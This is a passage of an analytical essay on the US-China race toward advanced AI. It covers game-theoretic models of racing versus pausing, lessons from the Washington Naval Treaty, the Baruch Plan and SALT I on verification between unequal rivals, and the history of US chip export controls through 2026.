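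Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a follower would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. A government also seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. An attack would be more likely if the follower could see that an intelligence explosion had begun. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would also make any crisis over the island more dangerous. Some strategists want to make the threat of sabotage a deliberate policy of deterrence.

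### What the earlier models found

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the project succeeds without a disaster. *Enmity* measures how much each team minds a rival's success. At the maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

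More knowledge of the teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and their capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

With full information, the leader gives up just enough safety to make it pointless for the second team to compete, so its risk falls as the capability gap widens. In this example, a gap of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.2 means an 80% chance. Armstrong and colleagues also found that full information, though usually more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability, can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners matters much more than skill.

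In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later applied similar reasoning to states developing a dangerous military technology. They found that when states learn a rival's capability, they compete less if the gap is wide and harder if it is narrow. A trustworthy estimate of the American lead over China could therefore ease the rivalry if it showed a wide gap, or intensify it if it showed a narrow one. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

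*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of leaders and followers, gives some reason for optimism about the follower. In the model, if the follower is weak or the two states are only moderately hostile, the follower does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

### When pausing serves each state's interest

In Armstrong's model, the harm from a disaster could never exceed the benefit of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues dropped that restriction in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and found that a moratorium on superintelligence can then be in both states' interest.

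The game has a leader and a follower, and each chooses to race or to pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, each state suffers a loss of C. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers.

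The leader's chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, and on how much luck there is in the race, σ. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

When the gap and σ are both 0.1, the leader has a 73% chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses gains a head start of 0.15, which is larger than the gap. The leader's chance therefore rises to 92% if it races alone and falls to 38% if it pauses alone.

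Suppose victory is worth W = 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of 2. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower has a 62% chance of winning. If it wins, it has an 85% chance of gaining 1 and a 15% chance of losing 2, so its expected payoff is 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.30) = 0.34. The same method gives the other payoffs, listed with the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
| --- | --- | --- |
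| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.19, 0.34 |
| Leader races | 0.51, −0.20 | 0.32, −0.07 |

The leader has stag hunt preferences and the follower has prisoner's dilemma preferences, so both race. The follower gets a payoff of −0.07 when it could have had 0.27.

The two states face different temptations because they start with different chances. The leader will probably win anyway, so racing adds little to its chances and exposes it to a catastrophe it could have avoided. The follower will probably lose if both states are careful, and cutting corners more than doubles its chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues express this as a threshold. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

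C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))R / (1 − s) − 1,

where s is the 0.85 chance that racing turns out safely, B is (1 − s)/σ, and R is the *rival's* chance of winning when both make the same choice. R is 27% for the leader and 73% for the follower. The leader will therefore join a pause once a catastrophe costs 0.39, while the follower will join only at 2.79. Pausing while the rival races takes much more fear: 4.31 for the leader and 13.42 for the follower.

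With W and σ unchanged, these formulas give the following stable outcomes for three gaps. The names in brackets are from Roussel and colleagues.

| Capability gap | Both race (Preemption) | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Only the follower races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
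| 0.2 | C below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

Inequality can both help and hinder a joint pause. Equal states can pause together at a lower level of harm from catastrophe than unequal ones, but over a very wide range of harm levels, each has to trust the other to pause. A gap of 0.1 makes the follower harder to persuade but the leader readier to pause on its own. Once the leader is sure to pause, a follower that fears catastrophe enough will join it. At a gap of 0.2, the leader may pause while the follower races.

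Luck also affects the follower's threshold for joining a pause. Doubling σ to 0.2 while the gap stays at 0.1 lowers the threshold from 2.79 to 1.19, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by less when the outcome is more random. In the formulas, the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds superintelligence, even though Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

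A "pause" here means a delay long enough to solve the safety problem. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds a superintelligence with no risk of catastrophe. A lasting ban would be different, and might appeal more to the follower, which would no longer face a 73% chance of losing to the leader.

Governments would also have to believe that C is high. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly do, and point to expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in November 2023. This evidence doesn't show how a government would weigh a 15% chance of catastrophe against defeat by its main rival, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

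### Why a larger disaster might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. Two equally capable states can each deploy an advanced AI system that has a probability π of being safe. The first to deploy pays an investment cost I and, if all goes well, wins a prize V. The other state gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. A failure costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

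- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- The other state: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state should deploy if the first payoff is larger than the second. Both payoffs include the expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out. In one example, the system is 80% likely to be safe, the prize is 30, investment costs 10 and the loser gets no share.

| Cost of disaster (D) | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Gain from deploying first |
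| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 14 |

In the last two rows, both states expect to be worse off than if nobody had deployed, yet each still prefers to go first. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the *suicide region*. When a disaster causes a loss of 100, the region runs from a prize of 12.5 to one of 37.5. When the loss is 1,000, the upper end rises to 262.5 and the lower end stays the same. A larger disaster makes more of these races irrational for the two states together, but gives neither a reason to stop.

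Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that decides against a first strike preserves the peace, so the harm a nuclear war would do counts only against striking. In Tan's AI race, a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

The two models differ on whether waiting makes a disaster less likely. Tan compares deploying now with letting a rival deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment, so waiting doesn't reduce the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' pause game, the risk depends on the winner's own choice, so a state that pauses might win and build something safe. Their thresholds therefore include C, while D drops out of Tan's.

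If waiting made disaster less likely, a large enough disaster would deter a state from deploying first. Suppose waiting lowered the probability of disaster by two percentage points. For a state facing a loss of 1,000, waiting would be worth 20, more than the 14 it could gain by deploying first, so it would wait. For a loss of 100, waiting would be worth only 2, and the state would still deploy. Tan's setup gives a reason to expect some such effect, because π rises with the time spent on safety research, but the comparison that produces the cancellation holds time fixed.

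Tan defends the model as describing a race already under way, in which each state takes its rival's acceleration for granted. That is reasonable if both are ready to deploy, but it fits less well when the follower has a long *catch-up time*, the time it would need to draw level if the leader stopped. A leader six months ahead can spend a month on safety without handing the decision to deploy to anyone else. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could make states patient again while a rival is far from deployment, but expects a sprint once the rival gets close.

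Unequal risks can also strengthen the incentive to race. If a state thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, it will expect going first to lower the probability of disaster by ten percentage points. That adds 10 to the gain from racing if a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and 100 if the loss would be 1,000. This addition, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is largest for the state that most fears disaster and least trusts its rival's precautions. An accident that frightened both governments might therefore speed up Tan's race, whereas it would make restraint easier in the pause game.

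In both models, it helps to give the loser something. In the pause game, with a catastrophe costing 2, the follower would join a pause if losing safely were worth about a fifth as much as winning. In the Tan example, with a disaster costing 100, the second state would need to receive 40% of the prize to stop the first from deploying earlier than is best for the two together. Such a deal would be hard to enforce, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could take the loser's share back.

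### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman conclude from these premises that racing is extremely dangerous even for the likely winner.

A follower that understands the stakes has a reason to attack before the leader finishes. If the leader finishes, it has a system that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces, so losing control of it would be a catastrophe. Losing control would also be more likely than in a slower race, because a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop safety methods. Finally, whoever controlled the system would have as great an advantage over domestic opponents as over foreign ones, so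 an American project to protect democracy from China could end democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will. A shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), likewise argues that the worse a race would be, the less reliable the verification each side can accept.

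Another example in the full paper is much less encouraging. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous, so it builds. An agreement would change its mind only by bringing the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, so the United States would need to be more than 90% confident that China would refrain. Whether 11% or 90% is closer to the truth depends on how bad each government thinks a race would be, compared with losing one.

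The strongest objection to the Manhattan Trap is that it gives both states the same payoffs. In the pause game, a leader might want mutual restraint while its follower would rather race. The leader might also see keeping its lead as the safest course. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the United States could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Armstrong's model supports the first part of this argument, since a leader with a wide gap takes fewer risks. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan requires China not to attack while the gap is opening and Washington to use its lead for safety when the time comes. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

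Advocates of racing also argue that American restraint achieves little if China races anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that any rival is certain to race, and argue that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. They do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoff for a mutual race because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone because a decisive advantage may be out of reach. With these payoffs, racing and holding back are equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against one that races. The dangers alone therefore don't make restraint the better choice. The case for restraint also depends on the further benefits they expect from cooperation, or on some means of discouraging the rival from racing.

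In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, the University of Hong Kong philosophers Babic and Wong (2026) reach the stag hunt without relying on the risk of catastrophe. They define a race as a contest for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI models are the reverse. A company can refuse to serve Chinese users, as OpenAI did, and one country's use of a downloadable model such as DeepSeek's leaves just as much for everyone else. Babic and Wong conclude that the United States and China would gain more by working together, through trade and by preventing mistakes such as an escalation that starts from exaggerated fear of the other side.

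This argument is persuasive for much of the AI economy, where a Chinese hospital can use a model without leaving an American hospital worse off. Military superiority is different because two countries cannot both have it, even if they run the same software. The ease of sharing software also doesn't determine whether a state would rather hold back with its rival or win alone. In the pause game with a gap of 0.1, the follower prefers winning the race to a joint pause until it thinks a catastrophe would be nearly three times as bad as victory would be good.

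## Three attempts to limit arms between unequal rivals

In the pause game, a follower needs more persuading than a leader because a joint pause keeps it in second place. Diplomats faced the same problem with battleships, atomic bombs and missiles. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922, but gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected a plan that would have halted its nuclear programme while the United States still had bombs. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limits that let each stay ahead in different weapons.

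### Why states refuse to prove that they are complying

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse verification because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. *Verification* is the means by which each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement. It is nearly always possible, because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it, so the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete.

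Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest example. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programmes, inspectors needed access to the palaces where he lived and to the security office that had hidden the programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, though it had suspended the programmes by 1996.

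An agreement therefore has to pass two tests. It must reveal enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that arms in secret succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it doesn't succeed, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. The attempt costs k, success is worth G more than punishment, and S is the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state complies when

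S[λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k.

Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. Suppose also that the rival's own spies and satellites would catch 30% of attempts, and that inspections could raise this to 60% before they exposed too much.

| Chance that secret arming succeeds in one period | Detection needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16% | Agreement without inspections |
| 10% | 44% | Agreement with inspections |
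| 15% | 76% | No agreement |

Small changes in the speed of arming make a large difference here. Coe and Vaynman expect limits to be easiest on weapons that are large, slow to build and unlike any civilian product. They also expect a ban to need closer monitoring than a cap, because one hidden bomb matters much more when both sides are supposed to have none than when each may keep a hundred.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

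After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning more capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that formed the core of a fleet. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building them for at least ten years. According to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*, he offered to scrap 30 American ships, finished and unfinished, totaling 845,740 tons. He proposed to base each navy's limit on its existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships, and to use capital ships as the measure of the whole fleet, according to the speeches in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921).

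The treaty's final limits on capital ships were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The ratio among the first three powers was 5:5:3.

Japan's navy wanted 70% of American strength and got 60%. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online explains that Japanese planners thought 70% would be enough to win a war near home in the western Pacific. American planners broadly agreed, which is why they held out for 60%. Both navies therefore believed that the ten-point difference might decide a war. According to the U.S. Army, American codebreakers had also read the Japanese delegation's instructions and learned the lowest ratio it could accept.

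Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted the ratio over the protests of his own officers. He argued that Japan needed good relations with the United States and could not afford the race. In return, under Article XIX, the three powers promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Hawaii was exempt, and so was Singapore, which lay west of the treaty's line for Britain. But the United States could not turn Guam or the Philippines into a major fleet base, so an American fleet fighting near Japan would be far from its repair yards, and each Japanese ship would count for more there.

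Hughes could offer that bargain because everyone could count battleships. They took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty called inspection of their numbers "clearly unnecessary". The treaty required each power to report when it began and finished a replacement ship, and to give the ship's size, but did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman are therefore nearly right to treat it as their model of an agreement that relied on each side's own intelligence.

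The same governments could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so reliable limits would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would find its stocks of war material dangerously low. France would then have known how little it could rely on a British promise of protection. The United States worried about Japanese inspectors studying its defences in the Philippines. This contrast is the best evidence for the theory, because the same states in the same years accepted limits only on weapons they could count without inspections.

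Hughes had measured naval power by capital ships, which were about to lose their importance. After the treaty limited them, the powers began a new race to build cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number. It did limit each navy's total carrier tonnage, in the same 5:5:3 ratio, but the U.S. Navy notes that the powers had filled most of their battleship allowance and little of their carrier allowance. The treaty also let each power convert two capital ships into carriers. Two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, had begun as capital ships.

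A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, dealt with cruisers. Japan had again asked for 70%. It settled for 60% in heavy cruisers and about 70% in auxiliary ships overall, according to Japan's National Diet Library. The chief of the naval staff tried to take his objections to the emperor. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces this quarrel to opposition that had grown among Japanese officers throughout the 1920s.

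By 1934 the opponents of the ratio had won. In November, Papers Past's *No Ratios* reported that Hirosi Saito, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, had called for one upper limit for all navies. A month later, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito gave notice that Japan would leave the treaty but denied that it planned to enlarge its navy. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, Cordell Hull (1934) replied for the United States that nations should have equal security, but that equal armaments would not provide it because their defensive needs differed. The principle was reasonable, but it also suited the United States, which had the larger allowance.

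Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, doubted that an arms race would follow. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934), he pointed out that the army and navy already took about 47% of Japan's budget. He believed Japan had assumed the United States would never build all the ships the treaty allowed, and that Japan would compromise once it saw them. Instead, Japan let the treaty expire at the end of 1936 and the next year began building the battleship *Yamato*, at nearly twice the old limit of 35,000 tons.

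The treaty ended because Japan left openly, with the two years' notice it required, and not because of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains well why the powers limited battleships and not bombers, but it explains much less about how long a follower will accept a fixed lower rank. They attribute the end of the naval treaties to political change in Germany and Japan. Japan's politics had changed, but the ratio had given the treaty's opponents a grievance from the start.

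### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of its wartime research, had expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted an international agreement before that lead ended.

The American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the resulting plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) describes an international authority with full control over nuclear production and research, and inspectors continuously monitoring every country. The authority would decide by majority vote outside the Security Council, so the Soviet Union could not use its veto there, and in practice the United States could count on the majority.

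The two governments disagreed about whether international control or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system of control was working. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic bombs first and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months. In July he rejected the American plan.

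Either sequence would have left one side exposed. If inspection came first, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories and handed over its nuclear programme while the United States still had bombs. Baruch's plan would have held the Soviet Union at its greatest disadvantage, with only an American promise that this would end. Even after the last bomb was gone, only American engineers would have known how to build another. If disarmament came first, the United States would have given up its one great advantage without being able to tell whether a closed society was secretly building bombs.

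Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the Baruch Plan, but their evidence from the following years bears on it. In a 1951 report, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons and would expose more American secrets. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA also expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from any detailed inspection of atomic research. American analysts wrote in 1963 that the Soviet Union mainly feared that inspectors would find targets for a first strike. In a 1959 proposal, the Soviet Union had made much the same complaint about letting inspectors in before disarmament was complete, and had suggested expanding inspection in stages as the weapons disappeared.

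The trade-off was real, but it cannot fully explain what happened in 1946. In the model, an agreement is always possible if inspectors can report whether a state is building a bomb and reveal nothing else. Even with such inspectors, the Soviet Union would have had to stop work while the United States kept its finished bombs, and trust the United States to give them up later. This commitment problem arose because the United States already had bombs, and it did not depend on what inspectors might have learned.

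There may have been no agreement that both sides would have accepted. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collects Soviet documents showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Catching up was a good alternative for them, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech. A rival that can soon catch up has little reason to accept permanent limits before it does.

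### SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors verifying the freeze. The Soviet Union refused because it disliked inspection and had far fewer weapons, so a freeze would have kept it behind. American officials also had doubts about the proposal, because inspectors might learn how American warheads got past defences.

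Eight years later both sides signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. One was a treaty restricting missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines) for five years.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, before any exchange | 656 | 740 |
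| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most allowed on submarines | 710 | 950 |

To reach the figures in the last row, a state had to dismantle an older launcher for each new one, so the totals stayed the same. The text froze land-based launchers at those already built or under construction but gave no number, so the figures for them are the American count.

The Soviet Union thus had 38% more launchers. The United States accepted this because the agreement did not cover the areas where the United States was ahead. It had about three times as many long-range bombers, as well as aircraft at bases in Europe and nuclear-armed allies. It had also begun to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each able to hit a different target. The Soviet Union did not test such missiles until 1973. The 550 Minuteman III missiles that the United States was deploying carried three warheads each, or 1,650 in total,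 enough to aim one at every Soviet land-based launcher.

The negotiators limited launchers because each side could count the other's by satellite. A photograph shows a silo, but not how many spare missiles are in a warehouse or warheads under a nose cone. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where the freeze had failed because satellites removed the need for inspectors on either side's territory.

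The comparison is less clean than they suggest. American satellites had been returning photographs since 1960, so they were already in use when the freeze proposal failed, although they improved a great deal afterwards. The balance of forces had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in Soviet inferiority, while the 1972 freeze locked in a Soviet lead in launchers. Better satellites made it possible to verify SALT I, but the Soviet Union also had much more reason to sign. The two explanations are hard to separate with only two cases.

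The United States also had several motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* uses the Nixon administration's negotiation of the missile defence treaty as its main example of a government pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage together. A freeze on launchers gave the United States a similar advantage, because the Soviet Union was building them and the United States was not.

Many in Congress saw only that the Soviet Union had the larger numbers. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it added an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Congress was now asking for equal armaments, although the United States had told Japan in 1934, when the American number was the larger one, that equal security did not require them. In 1974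 the two governments agreed to an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads.

Jackson had a serious point as well as a political one. Soviet missiles were larger, so each could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers had mastered multiple warheads. The exchange would be fair only while both sides kept their advantages, and the American lead in warheads was temporary, whereas the agreement itself preserved the Soviet lead in launchers.

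### What carries over to AI

China would find a ratio for AI much harder to accept than the one Japan rejected. The United States has between five and nine times as much compute as China. If negotiators followed Hughes and based the limits on existing strength, China would get between 11% and 20% of the American allowance, compared with Japan's 60%. An equal ceiling set at today's American level would instead be hard for the United States to accept, because it would have to stop adding compute at once while China could still grow its own many times over.

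Kato's bargain suggests a third way, which is to give the follower something that makes it safe to accept a smaller share. For China, that might be an American promise not to use AI to hunt for Chinese missile submarines and mobile launchers. This promise would be hard to check because software that searches for submarines looks like any other software, whereas anyone could see whether the United States was building a harbour on Guam.

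Some parts of AI are easier to see. Large data centres, like battleships, are big, expensive and few, and satellites can photograph them. But Cottier and Bye's highest estimate of the number of chips at Horinger was nearly four times their lowest, which is imprecise by the standards of 1922 or 1972. Closer counts and audits would need cooperation. Even an exact count would not show what a state can do with its chips, because better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware, much as multiple warheads let a missile from one silo hit more targets.

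Civilian use is a bigger obstacle. Hospitals and armies can use the same AI chips, and the same kind of overlap defeated limits on aircraft in the 1920s. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than equally important warships. They note that the powers between the wars could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have been easy to check but ruinously expensive. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats this as the basic dilemma of limiting such technology, because states want to restrain the military uses without losing the civilian ones. A ban on all large training runs would be easier to verify than a ban on dangerous ones, but it would give up more uses in medicine and science.

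Inspecting AI sites would also expose different secrets on each side. American laboratories have model weights and research methods that China could copy, so the United States would mainly fear theft. China might mainly fear that inspectors would learn where its compute is and how to disable it. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safer at civilian firms with no role in national security, but the leading American laboratories no longer fit that description.

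Inspections can sometimes be designed to reveal one fact and little else. The 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles had to cover a Soviet factory that made both a banned missile and a permitted one. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere, until officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. The Americans then designed a scanner for the factory gate that could tell the two types apart by measuring each missile's second stage inside its closed canister. This worked because the missiles differed in a measurable dimension, whereas a permitted AI training run and a forbidden one may differ only in what the resulting model can do.

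The old cases help least with speed. A battleship took years to build, so the other powers had a long *response window*, the time a state has to detect a *breakout* (an advance in breach of an agreed limit) and answer it before it becomes decisive. The Washington treaty could therefore require two years' notice and schedule a conference on new technology after eight years. Two years is more than three times the average lag between American and Chinese models. A state leaving an AI agreement also might not have to build anything first. Its chips would already be installed and doing permitted work, and it could switch them to a forbidden training run faster than any 1920s factory could have switched from airliners to bombers.

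## Chip export controls and the attempt to keep a rival behind

The United States is trying to preserve its lead over China in AI by restricting Chinese access to chips, without waiting for an agreement. Since October 2022 it has restricted the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that they rent in other countries.

### The case for keeping a lead

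The first benefit of a lead, which Aschenbrenner pointed to, is time for safety work. If the best American laboratory is eight months ahead of its best Chinese rival, it can spend three months testing a dangerous model and still be well in front.

Delay is also useful even if nobody builds superintelligence soon. When an American model becomes able to find flaws in hospital or power-grid software, defenders have eight months to repair them before a Chinese model can find the same ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gives a longer list of dangers in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Many supporters of the controls would add that a one-party state could use powerful AI to watch its citizens much more closely.

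A lead should also help in negotiations. China has little reason to make concessions over a technology it can develop just as fast alone, but more if the United States and its allies have something it needs.

Chips are the obvious thing to withhold because hardware is easier to stop at a border than research. The supply chain also has very few companies at key steps. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

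Export controls alone don't give American laboratories time for safety work, though, because their closest competitors are other American laboratories. If OpenAI is eight months ahead of China but one month ahead of Anthropic, three months of testing will put it behind Anthropic. American companies will use their lead over China for safety work only if they agree to slow down together or their government makes them. The argument for denying China dangerous capabilities doesn't depend on such a slowdown.

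### From the H100 to the H200

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them. It relied on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

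The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed and could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data more slowly. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data-exchange condition, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20.

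| Nvidia chip | TPP | Position under the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | Below the 2023 limit of 4,800 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Below the January 2026 limit of 21,000 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | Above both |

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking and extended them to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that supply an AI processor with data. In its last days, the Biden administration added a worldwide licensing system, the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would also have controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this system.

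Trump's policy changed direction several times. His administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

The rule implementing this, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many H200s as it had shipped to customers in the United States. It also had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The United States collected a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country on their way from Taiwan to China.

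These conditions were meant to let China buy H200 chips while keeping it behind the United States. American companies could buy twice as many H200s as Chinese companies, and only American companies could buy the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the anger of China hawks, who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power.

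### Beijing keeps the chips out

Few H200s reached Chinese data centres, mainly because the Chinese government kept them out. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that Washington had approved around ten Chinese buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few chips had been shipped.

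Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, reported that Beijing was considering letting in 200,000 H200s, less than half of what Chinese companies had requested. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licences were thought to allow up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

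In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Together they would have more than half the computing power of the Colossus 2 data centre, so Beijing was turning away a large amount of compute during a shortage.

The size of the stockpile is uncertain. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that covered 600,000 chips, each sold for $4,000, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales, or Reuters' two sources overstated the number. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping the chips, but gave no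 reason.

### Renting chips abroad

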